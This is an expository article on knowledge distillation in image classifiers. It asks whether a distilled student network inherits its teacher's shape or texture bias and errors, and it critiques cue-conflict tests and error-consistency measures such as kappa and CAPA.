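# Shape bias, texture bias and shared errors in distilled image classifiers

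## Teachers, students and visual cues

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs or internal features of another, already trained network, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly to get a small network that needs little computation and performs nearly as well as a large one. But imitation may transfer more than accuracy. Two networks can both classify a photograph of an animal correctly, one using the animal's outline and the other its fur, and they can be equally accurate overall while failing on different photographs. If a teacher relies on shape, does its student learn to do so too, and does it then make the teacher's mistakes?

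### Networks that classify images

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs from Flickr and other search engines. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became the standard benchmark, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images for measuring accuracy. Each photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows other things. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, many with much the same outline, so a network that ignored their coats would probably struggle to tell them apart.

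Most classifiers in this field belong to one of two families. The first, the convolutional neural network (CNN), slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of stripes, and later layers combine those responses over wider and wider areas. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which are common in distillation experiments, are CNNs with 18 and 50 layers.

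The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts an image into square patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a second vector that marks its position, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention, where every patch can draw information from every other patch. A ViT can therefore relate opposite corners of the image from its first layer, but it has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas every layer of a CNN is built to work on neighbourhoods. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, their accuracies were a few points below those of ResNets of similar size. The ViTs caught up only with training sets of 14 million to 300 million images.

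### Distillation on a single photograph

Take a photograph of a BMW. The last layer of the teacher produces a raw score for each class, the logit z, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. The idea behind distillation, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) put it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, is that the probabilities of the wrong classes are informative too. A good classifier gives the BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. Some invented logits for a teacher with three classes show the effect of temperature:

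| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 99.75% | 78.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 17.5% |
| Carrot | −2 | 0.0006% | 3.9% |

At temperature 1 the truck is about 400 times as probable as the carrot, but both probabilities are so close to zero that a student could get them badly wrong with almost no effect on its training loss. At temperature 4 the order stays the same and the differences become large enough to affect training. These softened probabilities are the soft labels, while the ordinary label is 1 for the car and 0 for everything else.

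The student sees the same photograph, and training adjusts it to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = label weight × cross-entropy + distillation weight × T² × KL divergence

The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability, at temperature 1, that the student gives to the correct class. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), where p is the teacher's soft labels and q is the student's probabilities, both at the same temperature. It is zero only when p and q match.

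If a student has the teacher's logits with the truck and the carrot swapped, its cross-entropy is 0.0025, the same as the teacher's, because only the correct class enters the sum. The KL divergence is 0.20 at temperature 4, against 0.015 at temperature 1. So only the distillation term trains the student to rank the truck above the carrot, and it does so much more strongly at the higher temperature. This term is multiplied by T² because the gradients from the soft labels shrink as 1/T². Without that factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Some papers write the distillation term as a cross-entropy between teacher and student, which differs from the KL divergence by an amount that does not depend on the student, so training is the same.

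In an early test on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. Training the small network to also match the large one's soft labels at temperature 20 reduced its errors to 74.

The distillation weight sets how closely the student follows the teacher when the teacher's output and the label differ, and experimenters choose very different values. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, weighted the distillation and label terms at 0.5 each when distilling an ordinary ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used the same kind of loss with a distillation weight of 0.2 for their main student and 1.0 for another, which was trained without true labels.

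Experimenters also choose the transfer data, the images on which the student is trained to imitate the teacher. These can be the teacher's own training images or a different set. Using a different set lets experimenters test whether a tendency the teacher learned from its training images passes to a student that never saw them.

The distillation described so far is output distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities. Feature distillation, which Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) proposed in *FitNets*, trains a middle layer of the student to predict the activations of a middle layer of the teacher. Because the two layers usually differ in size, a small extra network converts the student's activations to the size of the teacher's, and the loss is the squared difference between the two.

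*Contrastive Representation Distillation* (Tian, Krishnan and Isola, 2020) applies contrastive distillation to the final features, just before the class scores. The method pulls the student's features for an image towards the teacher's features for the same image and pushes them away from the teacher's features for other images.

### Shape and texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) define an object's shape as the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. They define texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. Fur and a wall of bottles are both textures by this definition, but a single bottle is not.

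In ordinary photographs, shape and texture indicate the same class. A classifier could identify a cat by its outline or its fur, so accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show which cue it used. To separate the two, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture indicate different classes. Their best-known example combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. For the altered image, its top three predictions were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a lemur) and black swan.

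They made 1,280 such cue-conflict images over 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to networks. Among the answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and the standard ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. Three other CNNs of the period also favoured texture, with shape answers ranging from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet. The proportion of shape answers has since become the usual measure of a network's shape bias. However, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that a preference under conflict shows what a network relies on in ordinary pictures.

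One explanation for the texture bias was that local texture is enough to classify ImageNet images, so nothing in training pushes a network to use shape. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. They took every ImageNet photograph, kept its label, and repainted it once in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, using a fast style-transfer method called AdaIN. The large contours mostly survive, but the surface texture now comes from an unrelated painting and no longer helps to predict the class. They made the cue-conflict images with a different, slower method, so that a network could not do well on the test just by being familiar with one kind of stylisation.

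Repainting the images seems to remove most of the local texture cues to their class. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by training CNNs that could combine information only within windows of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small for the outline of an animal. These networks had the correct class among their five best guesses 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% of the time on Stylized-ImageNet, where a normal ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

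Training on the repainted images raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% with no change to the architecture, so the texture preference was not simply a property of CNNs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the stylized-trained network had a top-1 accuracy of 60.18%, against 76.13% for the standard one. Because its shape bias is strong and has a known origin, the network is a convenient teacher for studying whether students inherit such a bias. However, a student that follows it closely may also pick up its lower accuracy.

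### What a student could take from its teacher

Ojha and colleagues put the question with a cat. Suppose that the teacher recognises it by the face, and that the student, left to itself, would have gone by the fur. Does distillation move the student towards the face? For a student with a shape-biased teacher there are three outcomes worth keeping apart:

- It adopts the preference for shape and also fails on the images where the teacher fails.
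- It adopts the preference but errs on different images. Two networks can both go by outline and still misread different outlines.
- It becomes more accurate, because soft labels are good training targets, and adopts neither the preference nor the errors.

A student can become less accurate as it imitates its teacher more closely. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With little transfer data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it cannot have copied the teacher exactly. As they added transfer images, the student agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was better than any single one, closer agreement came with slightly higher accuracy.

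*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a later study, reports that students never agreed fully with their teachers, although those that gained most from distillation tended to agree most. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) finds that students generally agree with the teacher on familiar kinds of data but often diverge widely on unfamiliar kinds. The images used to measure shape bias, such as a cat with elephant skin, are very unfamiliar, so a student could match its teacher well on ordinary photographs and still disagree with it on these images.

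Identifying any of these outcomes requires comparing the distilled student with at least an independent student, meaning the same architecture trained on labels only. Kihara and colleagues provide a simple case. Their teacher had learned from the recordings of an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness and so picks up edges better than surfaces. Their main student, a ResNet-34 working on ordinary photographs, had a shape bias of 0.375, so it still preferred texture. But the independent ResNet-34 scored only 0.212, which means the distilled student had moved a fair way towards shape. Its accuracy, however, had dropped from 73.9% to 69.7%.

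Comparison with an independently trained student matters even more for shared errors, because accurate networks agree with each other whether or not one has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues imagine three networks, trained separately, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of images, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70% because both are usually right. If distillation raises a student's accuracy, its agreement with the teacher therefore tends to rise too, even if it inherits none of the teacher's errors. An independent student shows how much agreement to expect without a teacher, and measures such as error consistency correct for remaining differences in accuracy.

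The independently trained student is a good control only if it matches the distilled student in images, augmentation and length of training, so that only the distillation term differs. In practice the match can be slightly off. Ojha and colleagues, for example, trained their independent students on ImageNet for 90 epochs and their distilled students for 100. That mismatch is unlikely to account for a large difference in cue preference, but it could contribute to a small one.

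Even if a student matches its teacher perfectly, soft labels might have changed it in some general way unrelated to that teacher's habits. Ojha and colleagues tested this with colour. Their teacher, trained on pictures with randomly altered colours, gave a photograph and its recoloured copy the same class 92.5% of the time. The figure was 71.3% for the independent student and 82.1% for the student distilled with the KL loss. When they repeated the distillation with a teacher that had no such colour training, the student reached 74.0%. About a quarter of the original eleven-point gain therefore appears without a colour-trained teacher, and only the rest is good evidence of inheritance. They also trained a student without any teacher, using soft labels made by adding random noise to the true ones. That student became slightly less sensitive to colour too, but the effect was much smaller than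 with the colour-trained teacher.

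## Measuring whether a network decides by shape or texture

Texture is harder to change than colour without damaging the rest of the picture. Researchers usually address this with the cue-conflict test developed by Geirhos and colleagues, which uses images such as a cat with elephant skin.

### Making the images

The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, clock and oven. They added 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured things showed many objects of the same kind together. The researchers replaced any source photograph that at least one of the study's four CNNs misclassified.

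A style-transfer program then merged a photograph of an object with a photograph of a texture. It runs an image through a trained CNN and adjusts the pixels step by step until the image's filter activations match those of the object photograph and its Gram matrices match those of the texture photograph. The activations record where things are in the image. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over the whole image, so it keeps information about which patterns occur but loses their positions.

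Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. Combining every object with every texture would have produced 7,680. Their analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture categories are the same, since these contain no conflict, and uses the remaining 1,200.

### From 1,000 classes to 16

The people in the experiment answered by clicking one of 16 category icons. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, and *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) explains how its output is converted to the 16 categories. The categories cover 227 of the classes, and the other 773 are ignored. Each category's score is the average probability of its classes, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. The alternative was to retrain the last layer for 16 categories,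 but in some small networks that layer holds more than half of the parameters.

Averaging stops a category from winning just because it has many classes, but it can also let a category with little total probability win. Suppose a network gives 0.5% to each of 100 dog breeds and 2% to each of two kinds of elephant. Dogs have 50% of the total probability and elephants 4%, but the answer is elephant because its average is higher. The result therefore depends partly on how a network spreads probability among similar classes, which soft labels are meant to change. In principle, that change alone could shift a distilled student's score.

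### What the ratio hides

The score is a simple fraction:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Papers average their scores differently, so small differences between their results may not reflect real differences between networks. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, reports the median of the per-category scores.

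Here are invented results for three networks on 1,000 cue-conflict images:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent student | 130 | 490 | 380 | 0.21 |
| Distilled student | 130 | 130 | 740 | 0.50 |
| Teacher | 600 | 140 | 260 | 0.81 |

Distillation more than doubled the student's shape bias, to 0.50, without adding any shape answers. The student gave 360 fewer texture answers and replaced them with answers that matched neither shape nor texture. If it had instead turned 180 texture answers into shape answers, it would have 310 of each and the same shape bias, so the ratio does not distinguish between these two outcomes. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) also warns that a network can score high by giving a few shape answers and matching neither shape nor texture on the other images.

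Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed this in real networks in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They reduced the precision of the numbers inside several ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell while shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. They also tested networks on pure outlines and pure textures, scoring each answer by the rank of the correct class among all classes (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on). The lower-precision networks scored worse on both cues.

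Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small perturbations designed to fool it, gives an even clearer example. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.22 and an outline score of 0.56. Another, trained against the largest perturbations of one type, had a higher shape bias (0.74) but a lower outline score (0.43).

A study of distillation should therefore report shape accuracy and texture accuracy, each as a fraction of all the images, alongside the ratio. In the example, they are 13% and 49% for the independent student, and 13% and 13% for the distilled one. These figures matter most when the distilled student is less accurate overall, because texture accuracy may fall faster than shape accuracy in a weaker network.

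Shape bias measurements are also subject to chance. With about 600 answers that count, a shape bias near 0.2 has a standard error of roughly 0.016, and the true uncertainty is larger because the images reuse the same 160 objects and 48 textures. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two individual students is therefore weak evidence that their biases differ.

### The share of the gap closed

A rise of 0.29 in shape bias means little until one knows how far the student could have moved. A useful measure is the share of the gap closed:

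share of the gap closed = (distilled student − independent student) / (teacher − independent student)

The share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closes is 0% if distillation did not change the student's score and 100% if the student reached the teacher's score. In the colour experiment by Ojha and colleagues, distillation with the KL loss closed 51% of the gap.

In the invented example, the student closed 48% of the gap in shape bias without getting any better at classifying by shape. It closed 0% of the gap in shape accuracy and 103% of the gap in texture accuracy, so its shape bias rose only because its texture accuracy fell to about the teacher's level.

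The share becomes unreliable when the teacher and independent student have similar shape biases. If these are 0.25 and 0.21, a chance movement of 0.02 counts as half the gap. The share can also exceed 100% or fall below zero, so the three raw scores should be reported with it.

### Texture in the background

In an ordinary photograph, the texture of an elephant's skin stops at the elephant's outline, but style transfer spreads it across the whole image, including the previously white background. A network that pools information from all parts of the image therefore gets much more about texture than about shape. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, measured this effect by fading the background to white in six steps.

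They also changed the task to resemble experiments on how children learn the names of objects. Each trial had three images: an anchor, one with the anchor's shape and one with its texture. The network's choice was whichever of the last two had features more similar to the anchor's, so every trial produced a choice. On the original images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape only 2% of the time. With the background completely white, it chose shape slightly more than half the time. The ViTs reached 70% to 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels came close to 100%. For the networks trained with labels, the original 16-category procedure gave a very similar pattern.

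Some of this may come from the new task. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights chose shape fairly often, perhaps because the anchor and its shape match overlapped pixel for pixel. But when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the shapes to random places, all the networks still chose shape more often than chance. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, the preference for shape was weaker, and some networks preferred texture when the shapes were large.

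Geirhos and colleagues had run a similar control, filling the silhouettes of objects with texture on a white background. The CNNs' texture bias was less pronounced, but the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet still chose shape more often than the standard one, so the difference between the two networks did not depend on the textured backgrounds. People also saw the textured backgrounds and still chose shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suspect that the icons, which showed the outlines of objects, encouraged them to do so. That may be so, but the icons affect only the human score, and people still favoured shape in another control even when instructed to answer by texture.

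When two students are tested on the same images, the background cannot by itself create a difference between them, but it can distort the size of that difference. If nearly every answer follows texture, a student that has become moderately more sensitive to shape may show no change. The networks in this study also gained at different rates as the background faded, so comparing different architectures is riskier than comparing two copies of the same network. A distilled student might have learned to ignore backgrounds without coming to prefer shape. Repeating the test with white backgrounds would help separate these possibilities.

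### Ignoring style without seeing the whole shape

A network that isn't misled by texture could still be using something other than an object's overall shape. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) took 2,400 ImageNet photographs and made two scrambled versions of each. Their program started from random noise and matched only the photograph's Gram matrices, which preserved the local patterns but not their arrangement. The task was to pick the odd one out of the three images. A network's choice was the image whose final features were furthest from those of the other two.

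Guessing would give 33%. People, who had two seconds per trial, scored 85.5%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 69.4%. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 52.6%, despite its far higher shape bias. Wen and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected a ResNet-50 trained with added stylised images, and found that the network often depended on one small detail that survives repainting, such as an owl's eye.

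This fits an older result, in which Geirhos and colleagues used Stylized-ImageNet to train a CNN that could process only windows of 33 by 33 pixels. Its top five predictions included the correct class 48.9% of the time, though most objects in these photographs are much larger than the windows. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) also tested 86 networks on the arrangement of whole objects and found that shape bias did not fully explain the scores.

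The odd-one-out test is not conclusive. Geirhos and colleagues count contours inside the silhouette as shape, so an owl's eye counts too. The test also requires no classification, so a network could detect how parts are arranged without ever using that to name an object. One ViT, trained to fill in hidden patches of images, scored 93.7%, better than people, which makes it doubtful that the task measures human-like recognition. Stylisation also doesn't always lower the score, since adding some stylised images to ordinary ones raised a ResNet-50's score from 69.4% to 73.3%.

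The comparison between distilled and independent students is still valid despite this criticism, but a positive result doesn't by itself show that the student has learned to use overall form. A student that moves towards a teacher trained on Stylized-ImageNet may have picked up the teacher's dependence on eyes and other small details, and it is unlikely to inherit a grasp of overall form that the teacher lacks. Researchers who want to claim that a student has learned overall form should run the scrambled images through the teacher and both students.

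### Weakening one cue at a time

When two cues conflict, a network may choose the more conspicuous one, even if it hardly needs that cue in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore took 800 ordinary photographs and weakened one cue at a time. Cutting an image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local parts. To weaken texture they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained:

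| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The same ResNet-50 architecture did much better on the 6 by 6 grid with modern training, so the architecture does not fix the dependence on local shape either.

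The alterations differ in strength, which weakens this comparison. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a bilateral filter close in strength to the one they used left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared alterations that removed similar amounts of category information, using blur to suppress texture and a distorting grid to suppress shape. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests they rely more on texture after all. But blur also damages shape, and more than the bilateral filter does, so this result isn't decisive.

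Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in a cue-conflict image contains such local shapes. A network that answers "bottle" to these images could be responding to the texture or to the shapes of individual bottles.

This criticism matters more for distillation than the one about backgrounds. A cue-conflict test can still show that a distilled student and an independent one have different preferences when the cues disagree, but not that they use different cues on ordinary photographs, because distillation might have changed the student's behaviour only on hybrid images. An experimenter could test this by blurring or shuffling ordinary photographs and comparing how much accuracy each student loses. The problem of unequal strength mostly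 disappears in that comparison, because both students face the same alteration. However, a teacher whose own training included blurred or cut-up images might confound the result by passing on a tolerance for them.

### Ambiguous images and restricted answers

Many cue-conflict images are hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images. People got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. In one image, a keyboard with elephant skin, the keyboard is barely visible. Geirhos and colleagues had noted in 2018 that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

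Reducing the output to 16 categories can also hide a network's first choice. If its first choice is "rabbit", which is not among the 16, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape in 4% of the images when all classes were allowed and in 20% when only the 16 categories counted, so most of the shape answers in the 16-category test were not the network's first choice among all classes. The effect on shape bias varies by network. Restricting the categories raised it from just under 0.20 to 0.22 for the standard ResNet-50, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.74 for the adversarially trained one with the highest score.

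Kim and colleagues' proposed replacement has 6,000 images, each a clean outline or a pure texture, and people recognise 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. But no image contains two competing cues, so the test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which cue it relies on when they conflict. The white outlines on black also look nothing like photographs. CNNs perform poorly on such unfamiliar images, which is why Geirhos and colleagues turned to cue-conflict images, and a failure on an outline might reflect only that weakness.

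Kim and colleagues argue that their test is better because it registers more shape preference after training methods that ought to increase it. This argument depends on whether those methods do increase shape preference. Kim and colleagues found that the approaches of Tartaglini and colleagues and of Burgert and colleagues also fell short by this standard, so the critics have not agreed on a replacement.

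Some evidence supports the original test. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared four networks with people on the cue-conflict images. As shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%, the networks' chance-corrected agreement with people on which images they classified correctly or incorrectly rose from 0.066 to 0.195. Some of this increase is expected because people answer by shape, so a network that does the same will tend to agree with them.

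Unreadable images add noise to both students' results, which makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't obviously favour either student. Restricting the answers to 16 categories is a more serious problem. It counts a network's second or third choice as its answer whenever the first lies outside those categories, and distillation works largely by changing the probabilities of classes other than the first choice. A distilled student could therefore give more shape answers under the 16-category rule even if its first choices among all 1,000 classes stayed the same. Scoring both students again with all 1,000 classes would reveal this.

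## Measuring whether two networks make the same errors

A student can have the same shape bias as its teacher and still disagree with it on every image. Suppose both classify the same 1,000 cue-conflict images. The teacher answers by shape on the first 500 and by texture on the rest, and the student does the reverse. Both have a shape bias of 0.5, but they never give the same answer. Shape bias is an average over many images, so researchers have to compare the two networks image by image to find out whether the student repeats its teacher's errors.

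### Overlap beyond chance

The usual measure is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* adapted from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two human raters. Error consistency uses only whether each network classifies each image correctly.

Take a teacher with an accuracy of 0.8 and a student with an accuracy of 0.7. The observed overlap is the fraction of images on which both are right or both are wrong, say 0.74. Much of that would occur by luck. If the two networks' errors fell on images independently, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which makes 0.62. In general, for accuracies p₁ and p₂:

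chance overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is the excess over chance, divided by the excess that complete overlap would give:

kappa = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

Here that is 0.12 / 0.38, or 0.32. A kappa of 0 means no more overlap than chance, 1 means that the networks are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and a negative value means that they share fewer errors than chance would produce. On 1,000 images, the example looks like this:

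| | Both right | Only teacher right | Only student right | Both wrong | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 560 | 240 | 140 | 60 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Observed | 620 | 180 | 80 | 120 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Highest possible | 700 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The networks share 120 errors, compared with the 60 expected by chance. Their kappa cannot reach 1 because the student makes 300 errors and the teacher makes 200, so at least 100 of the student's errors are on images the teacher gets right. The overlap cannot exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, which is 0.9 here and limits kappa to 0.74.

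The correction for chance matters most for accurate networks. Two networks that are each right 95% of the time have a chance overlap of 0.905. Even if they never failed on the same image, their overlap would still be 0.90, and kappa would be −0.05.

Two observers can have a positive kappa without sharing a strategy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group the parts of an image, shows that kappa is a rescaled covariance, so it is high when the same images are hard for both observers. For example, a network that relies on outline and another that relies on fur may both misclassify a badly lit photograph. For this reason, *Beyond accuracy* treats consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of similar strategies.

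### Kappa still depends on accuracy

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more concrete meaning. Imagine a student that, on some fraction of the images, copies the teacher's result (right or wrong), and on the remaining images is right or wrong independently of the teacher. If the two networks have the same accuracy, kappa equals the copied fraction. Otherwise it equals the copied fraction multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. With p₁ as the teacher's accuracy:

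kappa = copied fraction × 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − chance overlap)

In the example, the factor is 0.32 / 0.38, or 0.84, and the copied fraction is 0.375. If the student's accuracy rises to 0.8 while it still copies 37.5% of the results, kappa rises from 0.32 to 0.375. Distillation often changes a student's accuracy, so a small rise in kappa could come from the change in accuracy alone.

Rearranging the formula avoids the problem. The copied fraction equals the student's accuracy on images the teacher gets right minus its accuracy on images the teacher gets wrong. In the example these are 620 out of 800 (77.5%) and 80 out of 200 (40%), a difference of 37.5 points. For experiments with people, Klein and colleagues suggest choosing images that the people get right half the time, which makes the factor 1 whatever the network's accuracy. The same would work with a teacher in place of the people.

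Two networks trained in different laboratories can have a large copied fraction simply because the same pictures are hard for both, so the measure does not by itself show that one network learned its errors from the other. Kappa fails when the teacher makes no errors on the test images. It is then 0 for any student that makes some errors and undefined for a student that makes none.

### Giving the same wrong answer

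Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* that kappa treats all joint errors alike. If one network mistakes bears for cats and another mistakes bears for books, they fail on the same images but make different errors. Xu and colleagues compare this with a multiple-choice exam. Two students who both miss a question may have found it difficult, but if they repeatedly choose the same wrong options, they probably share a misunderstanding.

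The simplest measure that takes this into account is the agreement rate, the fraction of images on which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. It doesn't require correct labels, but it tends to rise with accuracy because it doesn't correct for chance. Two other measures correct for chance.

Xu and colleagues' own measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both networks get wrong. It is the fraction of these on which both chose the same wrong class, corrected for how often each network chooses each class. Two networks that answer "clock" whenever they are unsure will often agree, and the correction removes most of that agreement. This is usually sensible, but in a study of inheritance it can remove agreement that is relevant, because a student might have picked up its habit of answering "clock" from the teacher.

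*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other measure, CAPA, for language models answering multiple-choice questions. It can use either the models' final answers or their full probabilities. With final answers, it starts from the agreement rate and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models that have the same accuracy and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

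The table returns to the teacher and student with 120 joint errors, assuming 16 classes and, for misclassification agreement, a 10% chance of the same wrong answer:

| Same wrong class | Kappa | Agreement rate | CAPA (final answers) | Misclassification agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 120 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| 48 of 120 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 120 of 120 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

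Kappa is the same in all three rows, though a student in the last row is much more likely to have learned its errors from the teacher than one in the first. Misclassification agreement separates the rows best, but it depends on only 120 of the 1,000 images and doesn't measure how many errors the networks share, so it is most useful alongside kappa.

The two measures do diverge in practice. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) applied them to people and 31 networks that had classified distorted photographs. When contrast was very low, people tended to fail on the same images but gave different wrong answers. With one kind of mild scrambling, they failed on relatively few of the same images, but often gave the same wrong answer when they did. Xu and colleagues suggest that some distortions create misleading cues, which draw several observers towards the same incorrect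 class. A teacher and student could therefore share a wrong answer because both responded to the same cue in the image. An independent student would tend to respond to that cue too, so it is as necessary a control here as it is for kappa.

CAPA computed from full probabilities can detect similarities that final answers hide. If one network gives two classes 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their final answers differ although their outputs are almost the same. But the score also depends on confidence. The observed agreement is the probability that the two networks would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities, and this is low when their confidence is low. On a two-class task, two identical networks that gave the correct class a 60% probability on every image would score 0. Because training on soft labels may change a student's confidence, CAPA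 computed from final answers is safer for comparing a distilled student with an independent one.

Class-level comparisons are weaker evidence of inheritance because they measure whether two networks confuse the same pairs of classes, even if they do so on different images. A teacher and student could both mistake cats for dogs at the same rate without misclassifying any of the same cat images.

### What counts as an error on a cue-conflict image

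An image with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant has no single correct label. To calculate kappa, *Beyond accuracy* counts the shape as correct and any other answer, including the texture, as an error. By this rule, the ten people in the experiment were right on 62% to 86% of the images, the standard ResNet-50 on 18%, and the other CNNs on 12% to 27%.

Two networks that both prefer texture share most of their errors because of the scoring rule. If each is 18% accurate, they would both be wrong on 67% of the images by chance. Kappa corrects for this chance overlap, so its value depends on whether the networks give their few shape answers on the same images, perhaps those where the texture is faint.

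However, the removal may not be complete. Shape bias scores leave out the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category, but *Beyond accuracy* used 1,280 trials per network, which appears to include them. A network that classifies images by texture alone gets these 80 right. Suppose two networks are right on all 80 and on one in eight of the other 1,200, chosen independently. Each has an accuracy of 18%, like ResNet-50, and their kappa is 0.30, even though they agree no more than chance predicts on the 1,200 images whose shape and texture conflict. Researchers comparing a teacher and student should drop the 80 images before calculating kappa.

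A difference in cue preference also limits how high kappa can be. If a shape-biased teacher gives the shape answer on 70% of the images and an independent student on 18%, their kappa cannot exceed 0.17. If distillation raises the student to 40%, the limit rises to 0.44. Kappa will then probably rise, but mainly because the student gives more shape answers, which its shape accuracy already shows. The same limit affects comparisons with people. The ResNet-50's average kappa with people was 0.068, close to the 0 expected if their errors were independent, but the highest possible value at those accuracies is about 0.12. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise attributes part of the low consistency between people and networks to their different accuracies.

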